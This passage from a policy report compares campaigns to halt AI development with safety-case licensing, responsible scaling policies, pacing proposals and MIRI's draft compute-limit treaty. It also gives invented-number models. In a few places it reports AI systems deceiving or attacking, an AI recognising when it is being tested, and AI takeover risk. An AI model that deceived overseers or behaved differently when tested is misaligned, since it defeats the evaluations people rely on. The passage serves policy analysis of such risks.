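They still disagree about how much other measures can achieve. The staff member wrote that MIRI considers current alignment work insufficient, but not useless. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that it would remain insufficient, even with AI assistance and some extra time. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident enough in that work to do without a halt. Neither side needs to be certain, since a government or a campaigner has to weigh both how much each policy would help and how likely it is to happen.

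### An example with invented numbers

The following model compares a campaign for enforcement with a campaign for a halt. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let p be the chance that known safety practices, fully applied, would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that developers fully apply them if left alone, and a 0.9 chance if the law requires it. Suppose also that a campaign for such a law has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. The chance that developers fully apply the practices is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.70p.

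The chance that a campaign for a halt succeeds and the halt holds is only 0.3. In that case, research during the halt raises the chance that a sufficient method exists from p to p + (1 − p)/2, which is halfway to certainty. Enforcement follows, so if a sufficient method exists, the chance of a good outcome is 0.9. If the campaign fails, p doesn't change, and a sufficient method leads to a good outcome with a chance of 0.4. The overall chance of a good outcome is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 × (p + (1 − p)/2) + 0.7 × 0.4 × p, which simplifies to 0.135 + 0.415p.

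| Chance that known practices are enough (p) | Good outcome with the enforcement campaign | Good outcome with the halt campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.156 |
| 0.47 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.467 |

If known practices would almost certainly fail, the halt campaign does more than four times as well as enforcement, even though it usually loses. If they would probably work, enforcement is better. The two are equal when p, the chance that known practices are enough, is about 0.47, so even someone less pessimistic than MIRI, who put that chance at 40%, would prefer the halt.

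That result depends heavily on the other numbers. If the halt's chance of success is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the two campaigns do equally well when p is about 0.15. The same is true if the chance stays at 0.3 but the halt closes only a tenth of the gap. If both changes apply, the campaigns do equally well when p is about 0.03. A person could then agree with nearly everything MIRI says about alignment and still do better by campaigning for enforcement.

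There is little evidence on how likely a halt is. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two rival states that each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone, and pausing carries none. When the rivals are almost level and their leaders care more about losing the race than about losing control of AI, both race. If the leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing becomes each state's best choice. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing more attractive, because a state that races may win nothing.

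Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing. Their model covers only two countries and doesn't give a probability. It does suggest that a halt could become more likely as leaders come to see AI as more dangerous, so campaigners shouldn't treat the chance of one as fixed.

Researchers know even less about how much of the gap a halt would close. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 80% if rivals race and 6.7% if both obey a two-year pause, so the pause would close more than nine-tenths of the gap. With slower AI progress, the chances are 87% and 26.1%, and the pause would close about 70% of it. Results like these depend on the same unmeasured productivity of safety research.

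### What the example leaves out

In the model, a halt has no downsides. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would have several, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the risk of abuse is greater on the present course, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. The model also assumes that a failed halt does no damage. If the leading developers stopped for two years and the agreement then collapsed, more companies might be close to superintelligence than before.

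The case for stricter rules may also overestimate how well they could be enforced. The blog post *stopping ai is easier than regulating* argues that it would be easier for governments to check that companies had stopped than to check that they were using their computers only in approved ways. This reason to prefer a halt does not depend on ignorance, and it would still apply if someone solved alignment but careless developers ignored the solution.

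The most important omission is that people can campaign for both. Suppose enforcement still had its original 0.6 chance if the halt campaign failed. The chance of a good outcome would then be 0.135 + 0.625p, which is higher than with enforcement alone for every value of p. On these numbers, even someone who was sure known practices were enough should support both campaigns.

This only works if demanding a halt doesn't make ordinary rules much harder to win. Gyges thinks it does. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, he describes AI as a roughly normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are. He thinks calls for a ban add noise that gets in the way of better measures, such as safety tests and conditions for releasing a model. The MIRI staff member who answered MacAskill doubted that campaigning for regulation and monitoring of computing did any real harm to other safety work.

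By the model's rough estimate, if p is 0.8, campaigning for both is better unless the demand for a halt cuts the chance of enforcement from 0.6 to below about 0.33. If p is 0.5, the chance would have to fall below about 0.04. California adopted SB 53 in the same month that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, so a loud demand for a halt doesn't always prevent a modest law. However, SB 53 is much weaker than the enforcement in this example.

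## Could a rule that demands proof of safety replace a halt?

A law could let AI development continue once developers had shown that their systems were safe, instead of banning it. They would usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

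A rule that demands proof of safety changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Regulators usually have to show a breach or a danger to stop an ordinary product, so a product of doubtful safety stays on sale. Under the rule, a developer has to make a safety case and must wait until it can answer the doubts.

An AI developer could argue that its system is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Inability becomes harder to claim as AI becomes more capable, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can establish it. Safeguards might not hold against a superintelligence. To show that a superintelligence wouldn't try to do harm, the developer would need to know how to align one. If MIRI is right that nobody does, no one can write a sound safety case for superintelligence today, and a strict regulator would turn down every application. The rule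 would then amount to a halt until someone wrote a case good enough to pass.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore support the same law. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would expect developers to earn their licences soon, while MIRI would expect that to take generations. They would still have to agree on what counts as proof.

### Responsible scaling policies

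AI companies first tried something like this voluntarily. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. METR thought good policies, if widely adopted, would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

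Anthropic's policy, also from September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, a model is at ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it shows low-level autonomous abilities. Each level requires its own safeguards, and under the original policy Anthropic had to stop if a model reached a level before those safeguards were ready. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it seemed too far from the systems of the time.

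An RSP of this kind requires less than a safety case, because the developer must stop only if tests find a dangerous ability. If the tests miss it, the developer continues. Anthropic was stricter in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It treated the lack of proof as a reason to add safeguards, but not to stop.

### The dispute of 2023

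Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI for three years before joining Anthropic. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he welcomed growing public support for a pause but complained that its advocates had no coherent policy. He thought responsible scaling policies (RSPs) provided one. Under what he called "evaluation-gated scaling," a company may train a more capable model only if evaluations show that it is appropriate to continue. He considered good RSPs a necessary first step and feared they might fail without public support.

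Hubinger's plan eventually required tests that show whether a model is safe, and nobody knew how to build them. He accepted this in his replies to critics under *RSPs are pauses done right*, but argued that every story of success has to assume that some unsolved problem will be solved, since nobody currently knows how to make things go well.

That is a fair defence of a research plan, but a company also needs to know what to do if nobody ever builds the tests. A company that applied Hubinger's rule strictly would then stop, with much the same result as MIRI's halt. Critics doubted companies would be so strict. One reader worried that policymakers would hear a description of an ideal RSP and assume the companies' real documents matched it.

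Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made a harsher complaint in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They describe meeting many people who thought it would be best to stop progress towards AGI but who publicly supported only what seemed feasible. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. Their newest example was RSPs, which prominent people had endorsed much more loudly than they had endorsed stopping, so others concluded that there was an acceptable way to continue.

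In the most popular reply, a commenter argued that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable. Another suggested that many people didn't call for a stop because they didn't believe in one. This commenter feared that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead to accusations of secret dishonesty against people who really disagreed. Leahy and Gabe gave no figures on how many people privately wanted a stop while publicly asking for less.

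They singled out Paul Christiano, whose work on RSPs had been influential, for what they called "the loudest silence". But Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, was fairly open about his view. He wrote that governments that saw the risk as he did should already be adopting policies that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring better security or risk evaluation before developers trained larger models, even if those improvements took a long time.

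A commenter who found Leahy and Gabe too combative still thought they had reason for suspicion. Amazon had just promised Anthropic $4 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to decide that its models had not yet reached ASL-3. This objection is stronger than the charge of lying because it applies even if everyone at the company is honest.

The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Soares assessed both the government's requests and the companies' policies at the end of October 2023, just before the summit. He thought most of the requests were reasonable, but that the government should also have asked for independent risk assessments. He judged that none of the policies came close to being adequate, though some were importantly better than others.

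### What became of the policies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon later published similar frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York now require frontier developers to publish one. But Anthropic has dropped its unilateral promise to stop, and California's law, SB 53, does not require developers to make one. METR's doubts about voluntary commitments look justified.

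In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, should test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan because CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore benefit the developer, whereas under a safety-case rule the developer would have to wait.

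Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. He wanted mandatory outside testing above a certain computing threshold and government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed unacceptable risks, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*.

### When would Anthropic stop?

Anthropic wrote about stopping before it had an RSP. Its "Core Views on AI Safety", from March 2023, considered the possibility that AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In that case, Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem was nearly unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress while it focused on safety research. Anthropic said people should act as if they might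 be in one of these situations until they had enough evidence that they weren't.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

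That promise doesn't answer MIRI's argument. Yudkowsky also thinks people could build a safe superintelligence if they had the right textbook, but MIRI objects that nobody has it. A company could correctly believe that safe superintelligence is possible and still build an unsafe one.

Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small by training models carefully, looking inside them and holding them back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice will be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate. This is again the dispute over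 whether the main problem is an adoption gap or a knowledge gap, with Amodei closer to the view that developers mainly need to apply good methods carefully.

### Pacing in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first count of signatures, which later rose to 1,171. The signers include Amodei, Jan Leike, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

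The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or set conditions for doing so. Their request is close to MIRI's proposal for an off switch, though MIRI also wants governments to use the switch.

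"Pacing" is a convenient word because people who disagree can all support it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what it means or how to carry it out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take it to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability, which makes a halt the slowest form of pacing.

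In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying alignment in them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

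Dario Amodei outlined legislation in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block internal training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

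Parekh (2026), an investment writer, describes a further provision under which a qualified agency would stop models that crossed certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks that the provision, together with the power to block training, comes "close to a license to train".

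How close such a rule comes to a halt depends on who has the burden of proof. A model of uncertain safety goes ahead if officials must show that it presents an unacceptable risk, but waits if the developer must show that its safeguards match its abilities. Amodei's outline contains both ideas, so two bills that followed it could have very different effects.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed their own version in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the developer. But as Parekh points out, OpenAI names no government role and no means of enforcement, so a developer might have to convince only itself. In a commentary also titled *People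 must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### Who decides whether the proof is good enough?

Under an RSP, the developer judges its own evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He doesn't think the industry can restrain itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that these supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

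Amodei's November plan partly meets that criticism by giving the government power to block training. It also makes another suspicion more serious, that a company helping to write the licensing rules could use them against its rivals. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, had already called Amodei's September proposal a "moat", a barrier that protects Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic may well benefit from such rules, but that doesn't show whether they would make AI safer. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

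*International Agreements on AI Safety*, published in 2025 by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers whose models exceeded a computing threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, rather than any single company or country, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and it would need both the United States and China to take part. One reader doubted that the leading countries would give up their advantage, pointing to how hard it is to get large economies to agree to meaningful climate measures.

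Independent assessors can still make mistakes. The UK's institute, a natural member of such a network, had set up some tests wrongly before Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in July. Small error rates also add up over many decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors wrongly approve a dangerous model 5% of the time and that developers submit 20 dangerous models. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one model gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An off-limits rule, such as a ban on large training runs, avoids these repeated judgements, though governments would still have to detect cheating and resist pressure to lift the ban.

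### Can anyone write the standard yet?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that new reactors have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. Suppose a regulator wanted comparable assurance about an AI from tests alone, and asked for 95% confidence that it would cause a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no disaster in n tests would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tests. A developer could easily run that many, but the results would prove little if the AI recognised that it was being tested or if real use differed from the tests.

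Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown without waiting for one, because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI's weights produce its behaviour, so a regulator could copy the nuclear industry's safety target but not its method of proof.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule under which outside auditors must find a company's safety argument convincing before it can deploy a model, and the company must otherwise halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. He argues that this approach is unsafe because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

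Westover expects that a rule demanding proof of safety would let companies go on taking the same risks with official approval, rather than stop them all. Without a proper method, auditors would have to rely on confusing and disputed judgements while under great pressure to let progress continue. He also fears favouritism, since a vague standard lets auditors treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

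His prediction is about politics and could be wrong. An agency with a strong mandate might refuse every weak case, and he offers no example of a regulator that has tried. But his argument shows why a licence that no one can honestly earn might not work as a halt, since a regulator can accept a weak case more easily than it can set aside a fixed ban.

Amodei hopes that a year or two would make a large difference, which suggests that he expects methods of assurance to improve fairly quickly. Lifland, who like Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, doesn't think developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. A strict licensing rule would cause a short delay if Amodei is right and a very long one if Lifland is, so these forecasts matter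 more than whether the rule is called a "licence" or a "halt".

### What happens while the answer is uncertain?

The proposals differ most clearly in what they would have developers do when nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

| Proposal | Who judges | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policies | The developer | Development continues unless tests find a dangerous ability |
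| OpenAI's June 2026 framework | CAISI, without power to block | The developer can release the model |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A network of safety institutes | Development continues unless they judge the risks unacceptable |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | A government agency | Depends on whether officials must prove danger or developers must prove safety |
| Safety-case pacing, as Westover defines it | Outside auditors | Development stops until the company answers their concerns |
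| MIRI's draft treaty | Governments, through a fixed limit on training | Training above the limit stays banned |

Even a regulator that judged every model correctly might step in too late. Westover compares a rule that stops only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Someone could also steal a model, or the methods for building one, before the company deployed anything. And if companies only promise to stop in future, other countries have less reason to believe them and may have too little time to negotiate once a halt is needed.

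Amodei's waiting period would apply without anyone having to prove that a model was dangerous. Lifland finds the idea promising but thinks the period should be longer. Using his group's forecasting model, he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the arrival of AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

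A delay can also be too long. Westover concedes that demanding safety cases might hold back AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and later resume from a worse position. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds such worries out of proportion because she thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. She also thinks people would be unlikely to forget about AI for good if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. This second point addresses the fear of a permanent halt better than the fear of a rival, who could keep working while others waited.

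Westover would slow AI development before there is a science of risk assessment. As a stopgap, he suggests a six-month delay before companies can use new models for AI research, or a tight limit on the computing power they devote to that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and work on safety, and researchers would try to develop reliable ways to assess risk. He also wants governments to seek an international ban that would last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Under this plan, developers would have to stop before anyone knew what proof of safety should look like, and providing that proof would be a way to end the halt.

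## What do the campaigns for a halt demand, and do they share one reason?

Westover is one of many people who want AI developers to stop until somebody knows more about how to make AI safe. Several groups have campaigned for a halt since 2023, but they disagree about what should stop and when it could start again. They also give different reasons, some of which would still apply if researchers solved alignment.

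### From six months to no end date

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first appeal to reach a wide public. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

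That is a very high standard to reach in half a year. The signatories may have thought the missing knowledge could be found soon, or cared more about getting a first pause than about its length. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, so many probably held each view.

Soares signed the letter. Yudkowsky did not, and wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could well take at least half as long, which is at least 60 times the length of the proposed pause.

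He wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. This proposal is alarming, but it follows fairly directly from his expectation that a superintelligence would kill more people than any war.

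No leading developer paused. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute shifted the campaign towards new laws in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an open-ended pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, lasting until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI wants the pause to be permanent.

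PauseAI wants a treaty that all UN members would sign, and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve new models before release, as well as any training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters (roughly, weights). A model that small can run on a phone, so the agency would receive a great many applications.

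In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, makes a demand that sounds narrower, a ban on developing superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, also calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

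A ban on superintelligence is easier to support than a ban on everything beyond GPT-4, because it seems to leave room for better medical tools and chatbots, but it is harder to enforce. If MIRI is right that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, inspectors would need to enforce a limit well short of superintelligence, and the one-sentence statement doesn't set one.

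The Future of Life Institute now asks for a mixture of regulation and a limited halt. Aguirre (2026), writing as its president in *Statement*, wants governments to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. He would halt only the most dangerous abilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The rest of his demands resemble the rules that governments already apply to other dangerous industries.

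| Campaign | What would stop | Until when | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nobody can understand or reliably control them; propaganda, lost jobs, decisions by unelected company leaders |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe |
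| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Until people can build them safely and control them democratically | Missing knowledge; too much power for one company or country |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Extinction, lost jobs and freedoms, national security |
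| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Until exit conditions hold, possibly for decades | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence |
| ControlAI, 2026 | Developing superintelligence | No end date | No method exists to contain or control it |
| Aguirre, September 2026 | The most dangerous abilities, especially recursive self-improvement | No end date | Companies have already lost control of their products |

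### Would solving alignment satisfy them?

The campaigns for a halt do not all share one reason. Yudkowsky's 2023 argument for a moratorium rests almost entirely on the claim that no one knows how to reliably align a superintelligence with its developer's wishes. If someone published a method that every expert agreed worked, his argument would lose most of its force, but several of the other campaigns would still have reasons to object.

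One reason campaigners give for a halt is that the public has not agreed to AI development. The 2023 letter says decisions about it "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and the 2025 statement makes public support a separate condition from safety. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore, a PauseAI campaigner, hopes a treaty would lead governments to ask how much AI they should build, whereas companies now ask how much they can. She thinks even a treaty between the United States and China alone would represent the world's people better than the present race does.

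Another reason for a halt is concentrated power, which successful alignment could make worse. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owner wanted would make the owner extraordinarily powerful. PauseAI writes that such a system is too powerful for any single company or country to control. The group would keep the ban in place until there was strong democratic control, even if researchers had solved the technical problem.

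Campaigners also cite harms that have little to do with superintelligence. The 2023 letter mentions propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and its first footnote lists work on the social harms of language models alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. PauseAI would ban training on copyrighted material, both to help its owners and to slow AI down. These are the weakest reasons for a halt, because existing models can already write propaganda and replace some workers, and most of the proposals would let people keep using them. Ordinary laws on copyright or employment would deal with such harms more directly.

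The reasons can mix within one organisation. ControlAI bases its campaign on the claim that no method exists to control a superintelligence, which sounds like a technical problem. But Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, said in June 2026 that the problem is political and "not a technical problem". The two claims are consistent if Leahy was talking about the remedy, because governments can forbid a superintelligence without knowing how to align one, and the remaining work for supporters of a ban is to persuade people.

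MIRI welcomes allies who don't share its main reason. Scher and colleagues write that people who aren't worried about misalignment may still support a halt because it would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, war and misuse. This makes the coalition larger, but signatories' reasons vary, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people accept that no one knows how to make AI safe. For example, someone who signed the 2025 statement out of concern for civil liberties has expressed no opinion about whether training can instil goals.

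The coalition might also break up when its members had to decide whether to lift the ban. If scientists reached a consensus on alignment while the public remained opposed, people who had supported the halt only because no one knew how to make AI safe would want to resume development, but PauseAI and many of the statement's signatories would not.

### Alignment researchers who want a pause now

In late 2026 some well-known alignment researchers also called for a pause. One was Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was later chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and writes that the time to pause is now.

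Irving chose a figure of about 50%, which he doesn't claim is precise, because experts still disagree about several of the most basic questions in AI safety and he expects the answers to come too late for anyone to change course. His argument is easier to defend than MIRI's because it requires only that nobody knows how hard alignment is, while MIRI is confident that it is extremely hard. But his argument doesn't really explain why the figure should be 50%. Unresolved disagreement could also fit 10% or 80%, and readers who lean towards the optimists in those disputes will choose a lower number.

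Irving has also described a pause that a single company could start (*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, 2026). A leading developer would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale research on new abilities, and move the staff to alignment and product work. It would resume training if other companies didn't follow. Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against companies stopping alone. This is a pause and not a halt, because the company could start again without anyone having learned how to make AI safe.

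Paul Christiano's call is more surprising. In 2023 Leahy and Gabe accused him of "the loudest silence" on the subject. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen on a podcast published in November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if companies go ahead at full speed.

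Christiano wants the labs to pause further algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training AI, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. A company might train a very powerful system, see it misbehave and decide to wait, but that decision would no longer stop anything if China had already stolen the weights or the methods. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a commentary on the interview, Häggström (2026) also stresses that poor security makes it harder to stop even after everyone can see the danger.

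Companies already know a good deal about protecting secrets but have not fully applied this safety practice, and that failure is an important part of Christiano's case for a pause. The rest of his case is about missing knowledge. He thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the present hope is for AI systems to find the answer themselves while they are rapidly improving one another. Several approaches together might do better than any one, but developers would still have to recognise which had worked.

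How long the pause would last depends on what must be ready before it ends. In Patel's summary, it lasts until security is good enough, which companies could perhaps achieve by spending more and accepting some inconvenience. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reads him as wanting both security and alignment to be ready. A pause that required both could last for many years.

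Lifland expects it to take many years. His group wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The group then wants hard negotiation for an international slowdown.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed demand is the draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP limit that PauseAI proposes. By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models above PauseAI's limit, starting with GPT-4, so the treaty would stop them from training anything close to the models they now sell.

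According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, a developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would send its code, data and an estimate of the computation to a new inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the inspectorate could pause it if something looked alarming. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

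Inspectors can check these limits because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip that is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many, so the rule would affect many researchers and small companies but almost no households.

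The limits on chips and on operations support each other, because a cluster just small enough to avoid inspection could carry out a forbidden run only very slowly. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision, sixteen chips would need about two years for a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP.

New chips are fairly easy to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Inspectors would monitor the factories and approve sales. Chips that companies and governments already own are harder to track, and Scher and colleagues don't think all the owners would declare them voluntarily. Each side would suspect the other of hiding some. Intelligence agencies would look for them using sales records, electricity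 use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement by unanimous decision. The inspectorate could update the thresholds, and in an emergency its head could change them for up to thirty days without the council's approval. This would make the treaty flexible, but two governments would have a very large say over what scientists everywhere may do. Elmore would consider that better than leaving the decisions to companies, though a citizen of a third country might not find it sufficient.

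### Why some research would stop too

Scher and colleagues reluctantly include the research ban because better methods would gradually make the other limits useless. They assume that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, so a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a hundredth of that, 10²², after about 4.2 years. Runs below 10²² need no approval, so from then on a developer could legally repeat a run that is forbidden today. The secret project that would have taken sixteen chips two years would take them a week.

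Governments could respond by lowering the limits, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. This works for a while, but each reduction requires inspectors to watch smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching home computers would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would reduce the 4.2 years to about 2.4, and inspectors might learn of it only after someone had used it. The paper also raises the concern that a quite different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

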